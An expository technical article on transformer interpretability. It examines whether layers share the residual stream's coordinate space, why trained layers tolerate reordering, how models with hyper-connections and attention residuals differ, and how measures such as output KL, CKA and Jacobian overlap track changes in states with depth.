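# Reordering transformer layers, and whether the residual stream is a shared space

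## Transformer layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, in a fixed order. Researchers have swapped and shuffled the middle layers of trained transformers and found that the altered models often still work, sometimes with little damage, even though the layers were trained together in one order. This finding matters mostly to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside a model. Researchers in that field usually explain a model one part at a time, and a layer that works in several positions seems like a part they could describe on its own. Whether they can depends on how layers pass information along.

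### One forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A forward pass is one run of the model, from the tokens of a text to probabilities for the next token.

The forward pass begins with the embedding, a table that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, 36 layers, and vectors of 2,880 numbers.

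Then come the layers. Write $h$ for the vector that belongs to one token at some depth. A layer computes an update $g(h)$ and adds it to what was there:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + g(h)$$

The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is called the state. The bare $h$ on the right-hand side is a skip connection, which carries the old state around the layer unchanged, so the layer only adds a change to it. After the last layer, the unembedding multiplies the final state by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

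Each layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that run in parallel (64 per layer in gpt-oss). For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from their states, and adds the result to the token's own state. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, then works on each token separately: it multiplies the state into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function there, and multiplies back down. In gpt-oss the MLP is a "mixture of experts", a set of small networks (128 in the larger model, 32 in the smaller) from which a router picks four per token. Since the MLP runs second, its input already contains the attention output:

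$$a = \text{Attn}(N(h)), \qquad g(h) = a + \text{MLP}(N(h + a))$$

Attention also uses the states of earlier tokens, so $g$ depends on those states as well as on $h$. The notation $g(h)$ omits them for brevity.

$N$ is the normalisation before each sublayer. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the state by the root mean square of its $d$ entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight $\gamma$:

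$$N(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the entries first. Normalisation rescales only the copy of the state that goes into the sublayer and leaves the stream itself unchanged. A sublayer's output therefore depends on the direction of the state and hardly at all on its length, and an update of a given size changes that direction less once the state has grown long. The model applies one more normalisation just before the unembedding.

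Accounts of transformers often drop the normalisation $N$ from the equations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so for clarity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a simple rescaling that neighbouring weights can mostly absorb. This hides one of the ways in which layers affect each other. The divisor depends on the whole state, so every earlier update changes the scale at which every later sublayer receives everything else. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) estimated each attention head's direct effect on the output of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model, with the divisor held fixed. The estimates differed from the true direct effects by about 49% on average. Yet the same researchers could train the normalisation away by replacing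 the divisors with constants one at a time, with further training in between. The prediction loss on a filtered test set ended only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than in the best comparison model. Removing all the divisors at once broke the model, so a GPT-2 trained with normalisation relies on it, even though the model can learn to work without it.

### The sum and the channel

Number the layers from 1 to $L$, call the embedding $h_0$, and apply the layer equation over and over. The result is

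$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} g_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The final state is the embedding plus the sum of all updates. A sum is the same in any order, which makes a model's tolerance for reordering less surprising. But order can still matter because it can change the updates themselves. Layer $\ell$ computes its update from $h_{\ell-1}$, which contains all the updates before it, so if the layer runs earlier or later, it gets a different input and may produce a different update. Most of what follows is about how different that update is.

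The influential paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds on this sum to describe the residual stream as a "communication channel" that does no processing itself and that every component reads from and writes to. A component reads by multiplying the state by a matrix, which picks out some directions and ignores the rest, and writes by adding a vector. An attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions at a time, so two heads can use separate parts of the stream and not affect each other (normalisation aside). Two components can also be connected across many layers. Multiplying the earlier component's output matrix by the later one's input matrix shows how strongly they are connected, and the paper calls this product "virtual weights".

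Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until some later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads remove information this way. One reason to expect this is that many neurons share the stream's limited dimensions. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are already 100 neurons upstream for every dimension.

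### Why layers might be interchangeable

Before skip connections, a deep network was a plain composition, $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, and nothing tied the output format of one layer to that of another. One could relabel the hidden units between layers 1 and 2 in any order, adjust the weights on either side to match, and get exactly the same function. Layer 3 would need no change, because it depends only on the format of layer 2's output. The residual stream allows no such local relabelling, because every layer adds to the same vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can still rotate the coordinates, but only by rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

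In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from trained image classifiers. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced accuracy to chance, but most single deletions from a 110-layer residual network made no noticeable difference.

Transformer layers also have the same shape. Each accepts a state and returns an update of the same size. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) starts from the premise that all layers share one architecture and differ only in their learned weights, so any layer's weights will fit in any other layer's place. This makes a swap possible, but it doesn't show whether the model will still produce good output. In some models, layers also differ in more than their weights. Those in gpt-oss, for example, alternate between attention over the whole text and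 attention over a window of 128 tokens.

Some of the newest models depart from the layer equation itself. DeepSeek (2026) replaced the single stream in its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with several parallel ones. Stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, they follow

$$X_{\text{next}} = B\,X + C\,F(A\,X)$$

Here $A$ mixes the streams into one input for the layer $F$, $C$ distributes the output over the streams, and $B$ blends the streams with each other. The model recomputes all three from the current state. Anyone who swaps two layers in such a model must decide whether to move the mixing weights with them. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) covers another variant, in which each sublayer takes a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. The simple equation still holds for GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, which are among the models Garcia tested.

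### Ensembles, refinement and circuits

Two readings of residual networks, both older than the work on language models, would explain why layers tolerate being moved. One comes from Veit and colleagues, who expanded the layer equation. For two layers,

$$h_2 = h_0 + g_1(h_0) + g_2(h_0 + g_1(h_0))$$

and a signal can get from input to output through neither layer, through either one alone, or through both. With $n$ layers there are $2^n$ such paths. Deleting a layer closes half of them and leaves the other half intact, much as an ensemble (a committee of models that vote) survives the loss of some members. Most paths are also far shorter than the network. In a network with 54 blocks, over 95% of paths pass through between 19 and 35 of them, and the training signal comes mostly from shorter ones still. *On residual network depth* (2025) recounts a result that fits: a much wider and much shallower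 residual network could outperform a very deep, thin one.

The committee is a loose analogy, and Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks are not strict ensembles. Because $g_2$ is nonlinear, its value at a sum is not the sum of its values, so the paths do not separate into members that could vote independently.

The other reading is refinement. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that a run of successive layers keeps improving its estimates of the same features, where the usual view had each layer compute new ones. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave this a mathematical form. If the update is small, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the error that training reduces) after a layer is approximately

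$$\mathcal{L}(h + g(h)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + g(h)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

Training can lower the left side by making the last term negative, which happens when a layer's update points against the gradient. Each layer then takes something like a small step of gradient descent on the state. In their image classifiers, the updates did point that way on average, most clearly in the later layers. But in one architecture, the first few layers changed the state by up to twice its length, and removing them severely hurt performance. Even the main evidence for refinement therefore applies only to the later part of the network, where steps are small.

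Interpretability research on transformers has mostly worked from a rival view, in which different parts have different jobs and depend on each other. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of components and the connections between them, that produces a behaviour. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. An attention head in one layer marks each token with the token before it, and a head in a later layer uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. If those two layers were swapped, the head that does the copying would run before the marks it needs had been made.

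It is less clear how specialised the parts of a real model are. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When they built the circuits from whole attention heads and MLPs, the components were much the same across examples of a task, but also across tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second extraction method. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recurred across examples of a task. If there is a division of labour, it does not follow the boundaries of whole components very well, which makes it harder to explain a model layer by layer.

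### Measuring a change in the output

To compare these pictures one has to alter a model and measure how far its output moves. The most direct measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities $p$ of the original model and $q$ of the altered one, or output KL for short:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the alteration changes their probabilities from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4). Then

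$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.108 - 0.086 = 0.022 \text{ nats}$$

Garcia counts two layers as strongly similar if replacing one with the other gives a mean below 0.05 nats, and as different if the mean is 0.10 or higher. Individual values can be much higher than the mean. For the best-matched pair in GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found a mean of 0.036 and a maximum of 0.25.

Perplexity compares the model's predictions with real text instead of with the original model's predictions. It is the exponential of the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better. In the two-token case, if the first token comes next, perplexity rises from 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 to 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. If the second comes next, it falls from 3.33 to 2.5. Over a long text, these rises and falls can partly cancel, so a model's predictions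 can change much more than the change in perplexity suggests.

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It is easy to understand but rather coarse. If the probabilities of two tokens change from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4), the models still count as agreeing, while a change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) counts as a full disagreement even though the output KL is less than 0.001 nats.

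These tools let us ask whether the layers of a transformer share a space, whether their order matters, and whether each can be explained alone. These are separate questions, as the induction heads show. The two heads communicate through the same stream, so their order matters and neither makes much sense without the other.

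## Four meanings of a shared space

The claim that transformer layers share a space can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

1. *Same coordinates.* All layers use one set of axes for the residual stream. Nobody can rotate or relabel the axes at one layer, leave them alone at the next, and keep the same model just by adjusting weights.
2. *Same meaning of directions.* A direction that stands for some property of the text at one layer, say that a noun is plural, stands for that property at every layer.
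3. *Same distribution.* Over a large body of text, the states at different layers have the same statistics, such as their mean, their lengths and their spread in each direction.
4. *Mutual readability.* A layer that receives another layer's usual input still produces a useful update, so the output KL stays small.

The "same coordinates" meaning follows from the architecture and can be shown with algebra alone. The other three meanings depend on what a particular model has learned. Still, asking whether a direction at one layer is "the same" as a direction at another only makes sense if the layers have common axes.

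### One rotation for the whole stream

Let $Q$ be a rotation, meaning a matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$, which preserves lengths and angles. (This definition also admits reflections and reorderings of the axes, which work the same way here.) Suppose someone replaces every state $h$ with $Qh$. To compensate, they multiply each matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $Q^\top$. Since $WQ^\top Qh = Wh$, each layer computes what it did before. They also multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, and the sum becomes

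$$Qh + Q\,g(h) = Q\,(h + g(h))$$

Every later state rotates in the same way, and the unembedding reverses the rotation at the end. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that the altered transformer gives the same outputs as the original. The coordinate system of the stream as a whole is therefore arbitrary.

The argument that all layers must nevertheless share them has three premises. The skip connection copies the state and has no weights. Every layer adds its update to that copy. And a change of coordinates may alter only the weights, since otherwise it would produce a different architecture. Now try to give each layer its own rotation, so that $\tilde h_\ell = Q_\ell h_\ell$. The layer equation becomes

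$$\tilde h_{\ell+1} = Q_{\ell+1}Q_\ell^\top\,\tilde h_\ell + Q_{\ell+1}\,g(h_\ell)$$

The layer's output matrices can absorb the $Q_{\ell+1}$ in the last term. But $Q_{\ell+1}Q_\ell^\top$ acts on the old state in the skip connection, which has no weights to absorb it. Plain addition therefore requires $Q_{\ell+1}Q_\ell^\top = I$, so the two rotations must be equal. The same applies to every pair of neighbouring layers, so the whole stream must share a single rotation.

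Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this restriction in practice. They wanted to shrink models by rotating the stream until some coordinates hardly varied and then deleting those coordinates. The models had the same coordinates throughout, but the stream's distribution changed from one sublayer to the next, and so did its directions of high and low variance. Each sublayer therefore needed its own rotation, so they had to insert an extra matrix into every skip connection.

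The restriction also appears in work on merging, which means averaging the weights of two models. Merging separately trained models works badly unless the units of one are first reordered to match the other. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, did this for pairs of BERT models, an older kind of transformer that fills in missing words. They could reorder the hidden units of each layer's MLP separately, because only that layer's own matrices touch them. The residual stream needed a single reordering for all the matrices from the embedding to the output, because each residual connection adds two vectors whose entries must be in the same order. For comparison, they tried a separate reordering at each residual connection, which does not preserve the model's function. The need for a single reordering follows from the same algebra, so this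 work adds no independent evidence about what trained layers have in common.

Normalisation complicates the argument but does not overturn it. A rotation leaves the divisor in RMSNorm unchanged but a stretch does not, so the freedom covers rotations and not every invertible matrix. The learned weights $\gamma$ act on individual coordinates and so do not commute with a rotation, but because they sit between the stream and the layer's input matrices, they can be multiplied into those matrices beforehand. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which loses nothing because no layer ever reads the mean.

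BERT is a harder case because it applies LayerNorm after the addition, which normalises the old state along with the sublayer's output. At every sublayer, $\gamma$ therefore rescales the axes of the stream itself, and no neighbouring matrix can absorb this scaling. Rotating the stream then generally changes the model, but reordering its axes still works if one reorders $\gamma$ as well, as Verma and Elbayad do. BERT's layers still share their axes, though the scale along each axis can change with depth.

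### Fixed axes, moving content

The matrix $Q_{\ell+1}Q_\ell^\top$ cannot sit on a plain skip connection, but a layer can supply it through its own update. Call it $R$. A layer that writes

$$g(h) = (R - I)\,h$$

turns the whole state, because $h + (R - I)h = Rh$. It adds its update in the same coordinates as every other layer, and it moves everything in the stream to a new direction.

Take a stream with two dimensions and a turn of 90 degrees:

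$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R - I = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that before this layer the first coordinate measures how strongly the model represents "plural" and the second how strongly it represents "past tense". A state of $(3, 1)$ gets the update $(-4, 2)$ and becomes $(-1, 3)$. A probe (a simple reader fitted to detect plurals) on the first coordinate gets 3 before the layer and −1 after it. The model has lost nothing, since the 3 is now in the second coordinate, and later layers that trained alongside this one will read it from there. But a direction no longer means what it meant one layer earlier, even though the layers use the same coordinates.

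The example also shows that two layers can have the same distribution even when every direction has changed its meaning, because a 90-degree turn leaves the distribution unchanged if the states are spread evenly around a circle. Conversely, a layer that writes $g(h) = h$ doubles every state, which changes the distribution but not the meaning of the directions. After normalisation, a later layer still gets practically the same input as before, so mutual readability can hold without the same distribution.

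Moving a layer that reads plurals from the second coordinate to a position before the turn makes it read 1, the value for past tense, instead of 3. But swapping two consecutive turning layers changes nothing, since both apply the same $R$. A harmless swap therefore doesn't prove that features keep the same directions, because here the directions change meaning at each of the two swapped layers.

Rough versions of this do occur in trained models. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found that the concept directions in a 12-layer model of GPT-2's size turn together by about 29 degrees per layer. An update that turns a state by an angle $\theta$ has $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times the state's length. This is 1.41 for 90 degrees, which is a very large update, but only 0.17 for 10 degrees, and nine layers of 10 degrees each add up to the full turn. Normalisation removes the state's length from the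 layer's input, so a layer can make an exact turn only for states of one length. A layer that turns states of length 1 by 90 degrees would turn a state of length 2 by only 45.

### Separately trained models

Two separately trained models have no skip connection between them, and nothing forces their coordinates to agree. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested how far the coordinates disagree and whether a rotation would bring them into agreement. The test used two groups of small models. The first group were two-layer transformers, with about 104,000 parameters each, that tracked nested brackets. The second were nine copies of Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model, each trained from a different random starting point.

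The test used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of feature directions for a model's states. An encoder determines which few features are active in a state, and a decoder rebuilds the state from them. McCann trained an autoencoder on one model and applied it to the states of another. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the mean state, and negative for anything worse than that guess. McCann then ran the same texts through both models, fitted the rotation that best mapped one model's states onto the other's, and repeated the test. McCann also measured the correlation between a feature's activity in the two models.

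| | Bracket models | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, no rotation | below 0 at every internal point | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance, after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Feature correlation, no rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Feature correlation, after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The bracket models in the table had identical, frozen input and output weights. A second set without these shared weights did about as well, with scores rising from between −1.53 and −0.58 to between 0.965 and 0.987. In Pythia, the fitted matrices looked like random rotations. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for random rotations in 512 dimensions. Oskin reports a similar result for two models trained from different starting points. After the models were aligned by their output directions, the frames that held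 their concepts were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated frames would be.

The explained variance makes the repair look more complete than it is. In the bracket models, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a rotation that only aligned the directions of high variance would do nearly as well as one that matched features. The feature correlations are a harder test, and they were still only moderate after rotation. McCann also looked for a rotation and reordering that would match the bracket models' weights, but the remaining error was over 260 times the threshold set in advance. So these models are not rotated copies of each other, even if one matrix maps most of the variation in one model's states onto the other's.

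Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When each Pythia model had its own autoencoder, the two dictionaries matched closely in the middle layers, with an average best cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But if the states rotate, the dictionary should rotate with them, and a random rotation would leave a best cosine of only about 0.2, the value expected by chance among several thousand directions in 512 dimensions. The dictionaries may match because the autoencoders began training from the same random values and kept much of them.

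McCann fitted a separate matrix at each point in the network. By the argument about skip connections, an exact rotated copy would need only one matrix for all of them, and these results don't show how close real pairs come to that. They also cover only models of up to 71 million parameters. McCann's summary post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists models above ten billion parameters as untested. It also predicts, but does not test, that rotating steering vectors (directions that researchers add to a state to change a model's behaviour) would help them transfer. Without rotation, three steering vectors disturbed the output of other Pythia models 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the model they came from.

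Unlike layers of different models, two layers of a single model share the same coordinates, so comparing their axes requires no fitted matrix. If a probe trained at layer 5 fails at layer 15, the model has moved or changed the content that the probe was reading.

### Special coordinates

Research on "privileged bases" asks whether individual coordinates are special, which is a different question from whether layers use the same coordinates. In theory they should not be special, because layers read and write through full matrices, so a feature has no reason to line up with a particular coordinate rather than a random direction. In practice, a few coordinates of large models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated why, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates.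 At a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced such outliers somewhere in a test batch.

Their general measure was kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features lie in random directions, the entries of a state should roughly follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's states was far higher. After one random rotation of the same states, it was almost exactly 3, so the excess depended on the model's original coordinates.

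Removing the parts of LayerNorm that depend on the coordinates did not get rid of the outliers, but it made the model's function independent of the choice of axes, so the researchers could test the rotation argument directly. They multiplied all the matrices of the trained model by a random rotation or its transpose, and the loss barely changed from about 3.02 nats. Then they trained a model in which every read from the stream and every write to it went through its own fixed random rotation. It learned as well as the ordinary model, and the outliers nearly vanished. The researchers suspect, but did not prove, that the outliers come from the training algorithm, Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately and so treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions.

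The model with independent rotations shows why this is a separate question. Its stream still had plain skip connections, and each layer learned weights to suit the rotations before and after it. Unlike the ordinary model, it has almost no special coordinates, but in both models all layers add to one stream with one set of axes.

### Models without a plain identity path

The rotation argument's first premise, that the skip connection copies the state, does not hold in some recent models. DeepSeek's parallel streams use the update $X_{\text{next}} = BX + C\,F(AX)$, where $X$ usually holds four streams as its rows, each as long as an ordinary state. They come from a design called hyper-connections, which Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) modified for large-scale training in *mHC*. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model that uses a version of hyper-connections.

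The matrix $B$, which blends the streams, is only four by four and never mixes one coordinate with another. Rotating every row therefore commutes with it:

$$B\,(XQ^\top) = (BX)\,Q^\top$$

The same holds for $A$ and $C$, and the weights that compute all three from the state can absorb $Q$, so applying one rotation to the whole model still changes nothing. The streams can't each have their own rotation, because $A$ adds them together before the layer reads them, so they still share a space in the "same coordinates" sense.

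What a plain skip connection guarantees, and $B$ does not, is that old content arrives at its original strength. In the original hyper-connections, $B$ could take any values, and over the depth of a 27-billion-parameter model its repeated application amplified signals by up to 3,000 times. Xie and colleagues therefore require the entries of $B$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. The product of such matrices has the same property. With the approximation they use, the largest amplification fell to about 1.6. Since the columns sum to one, mixing also leaves the average $\bar h$ of the streams unchanged:

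$$\bar h_{\text{next}} = \bar h + \bar c\,F(AX)$$

where $\bar c$ is the average entry of $C$. This is the ordinary layer equation with a variable step size. So "one stream" in such a model could mean one of the four rows, or their average, which has a plain identity path, or the mixture $AX$ that a layer actually reads. Because $A$ varies from layer to layer, a feature can keep its direction and still be strong in one layer's input and faint in another's.

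Trained models seem to use little of this freedom to mix. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that $B$ ends up close to the identity matrix in the constrained designs, so each stream nearly has its own plain skip connection. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) also found little mixing after the early layers, with signal and interpretable features gathered in one dominant stream. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that a typical sublayer effectively used about two of the four streams, but the dominant one changed with depth, and the streams continued to point in different directions.

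Even streams that look alike may not be interchangeable. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, set two of them to zero at a given layer, and then restored one. After they zeroed streams 0 and 1, restoring stream 0 undid 84% of the output KL on average, while restoring stream 1 undid 59%. They note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. Anyone probing such a model has to specify which stream to read as well as which direction.

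Attention Residuals, the Kimi team's design in which weighted mixtures of earlier outputs replace the plain sum, goes further and has no running state. With $v_0$ for the embedding and $v_i$ for the output of layer $i$, *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $\ell$ as

$$a_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{\ell,i}\,v_i$$

with positive weights that sum to one and depend on the token. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a cheaper variant that adds up outputs within groups of four layers and weights the groups. Each layer sees its own blend, so an earlier update can count for a lot at one layer and for almost nothing at the next. But the weights are plain numbers, and a rotation of every $v_i$ rotates the sum. The argument for same coordinates therefore needs less than its first premise claimed. It is enough that the model combines whole vectors using numbers,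 and not using matrices that act on their coordinates.

Layers can still share a space when there is a matrix on the skip connection. *Orthogonal and Idempotent Transformations for Learning Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that any network that rotates the old state at every skip connection has an equivalent network with plain ones. The axes follow the rotations, and the weights are adjusted to match. The choice of rotation also seems not to affect a model's quality. When Oskin built a fixed rotation into the stream partway through the network, 25 training runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. But no fixed choice of axes could undo a matrix that acted on the coordinates and changed from token to token.

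## How states and feature directions change with depth

In a model with plain skip connections, all layers share the same axes regardless of training. The lengths of the states, their spread along those axes, and which directions represent which features all depend on training, so researchers have to measure them.

### Growth of the stream

States get longer with depth. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found this in six Pythia models. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, studied 38 language models and found roughly exponential growth, meaning that each layer multiplies the length by about the same factor. In untrained models, states instead moved about equally far at every layer.

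Updates of one fixed length in unrelated directions could not produce exponential growth, because $n$ of them add up to only about $\sqrt{n}$ times the length of one. Late layers must therefore write longer updates than early ones. They also need longer updates to have the same effect. An update of length $u$ at a right angle to a state of length $s$ turns the state by

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{u}{s}$$

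so an update of length 1 turns a state of length 2 by 27 degrees, but a state of length 10 by only 6 degrees.

Moving a layer changes the size of its update relative to the state. Normalisation removes the state's length from the layer's input, so the layer's update has roughly its usual length wherever the layer runs. A late layer that runs early therefore adds a long update to a short state, while an early layer that runs late adds a short update to a long state and barely changes its direction.

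Growth also makes a layer less sensitive to what earlier layers wrote. If an update depends only on the direction of the state, then $g(ch) = g(h)$ for any positive number $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $h$ gives

$$g'(c\,h) = \frac{1}{c}\,g'(h)$$

where $g'$ is the matrix of derivatives. When the state is twice as long, a small change in it alters the update half as much. For the attention sublayer this is exact apart from the small constant $\varepsilon$. For the MLP it is an approximation, since the MLP reads the sum of the state and the attention output.

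### Similarity scores and their pitfalls

The simplest way to compare the states of two layers is to take their cosine, but a common mean can inflate it. Suppose every state has a part of length 3 that is the same for all texts and layers, and an individual part of length 1 orthogonal to it. Even if the individual parts at two layers are orthogonal to each other, the cosine is $3^2/(3^2+1^2) = 0.9$. Lawson and colleagues therefore subtracted each layer's mean state before comparing neighbouring layers. The states were still fairly similar, and more so in larger models.

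Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two layers over a whole set of texts. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the states at the two layers, one row per text, with the means subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotating all the states at one layer leaves it unchanged, so even a score of 1 doesn't show that directions have kept their meaning.

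A few high-variance coordinates can dominate CKA even after the mean is subtracted. For example, two layers might each have 1,000 coordinates, one of which is identical at both layers and has ten times the standard deviation of the others. Even if the other 999 are unrelated between the layers, the CKA is about 0.91.

Too few texts inflate the score as well. For $n$ texts and $d$ dimensions, unrelated random states score about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 when there are as many texts as dimensions. A LessWrong post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, used a version of CKA that corrects for this bias. Two Llama models of different sizes scored 0.91 at their best-matched layers, but four pairs from different model families scored only 0.18 to 0.22. The post also cites 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues, in which recalibration removed much of the similarity previously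 reported between models.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared layers by which texts they place close together, using 2,048 web texts and 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text and layer, they found the ten other texts with the most similar states at the last token, then counted how many of these neighbours each pair of layers shared. For one text about a climbing course, layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B shared no neighbours. But layer 10 shared seven with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and layer 30 shared six with Gemma's layer 40. Across all the models, neighbours tended to differ between depths within a model but match between models at similar relative depths.

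A rotation preserves every cosine, so it cannot change a text's neighbours. Since the neighbours do change between layers, the layers must do more than rotate a fixed arrangement of texts. Separately trained models go through similar changes, so the changes are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But they may be weak evidence about individual features. Many of the climbing text's neighbours at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. If a strong feature like that invitation fades, or another becomes stronger, the neighbours can change completely while every direction keeps its meaning.

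Much less changes from one layer to the next. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fitted one linear map per topic, shared across all 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B, to predict each state from the state one layer before.

| Step | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
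| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because Kayal and Dashti define variance explained as one minus the squared relative error, without subtracting the mean, so any large component that states share raises it. They also tested a baseline that predicts no change. On five topics, averaged over all layers, its error was 24.5% of the state's length, compared with 19.0% for the linear map. Most of the map's accuracy therefore comes from each layer changing the state rather little. The low scores at both ends are more informative, because they show that the first few layers and the last one transform states in ways that the map for the middle layers cannot capture.

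### What a layer does to small changes

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix that describes how a small change in the incoming state changes the outgoing one. For the layer equation, it is $J = I + g'(h)$, where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed it for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples.

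They compared the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. An overlap of 1 means that both sets span the same subspace. Unrelated directions would overlap by about 0.016 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. In Llama, the overlap rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Early layers therefore turn small changes in new directions, while late layers mostly keep them in the same subspace.

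Even in late layers, the updates themselves line up only weakly with what the layers read. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity from the Jacobian, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. The update also becomes smaller relative to the copy in the skip connection. The ratio of the size of $g'(h)$ to that of the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52 over the depth of the model. A growing stream would produce a decline like this, because longer states make $g'(h)$ smaller.

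The turning in early and middle layers comes from training. An untrained OLMo had an average overlap of 0.95 in its middle layers, compared with 0.65 after training. But the turning may have no special structure. Fernando and Guitchounts report that about 98% of the Jacobian's eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each corresponding to a rotation and a stretch. In a matrix of that size filled with independent random numbers, nearly 99% would come in such pairs. Oskin got a similar result by fitting the best linear matrix to each layer's update in 12-layer models. Measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, the part of this matrix that turns states was about 68% as large as the whole, compared with 71% for a random matrix.

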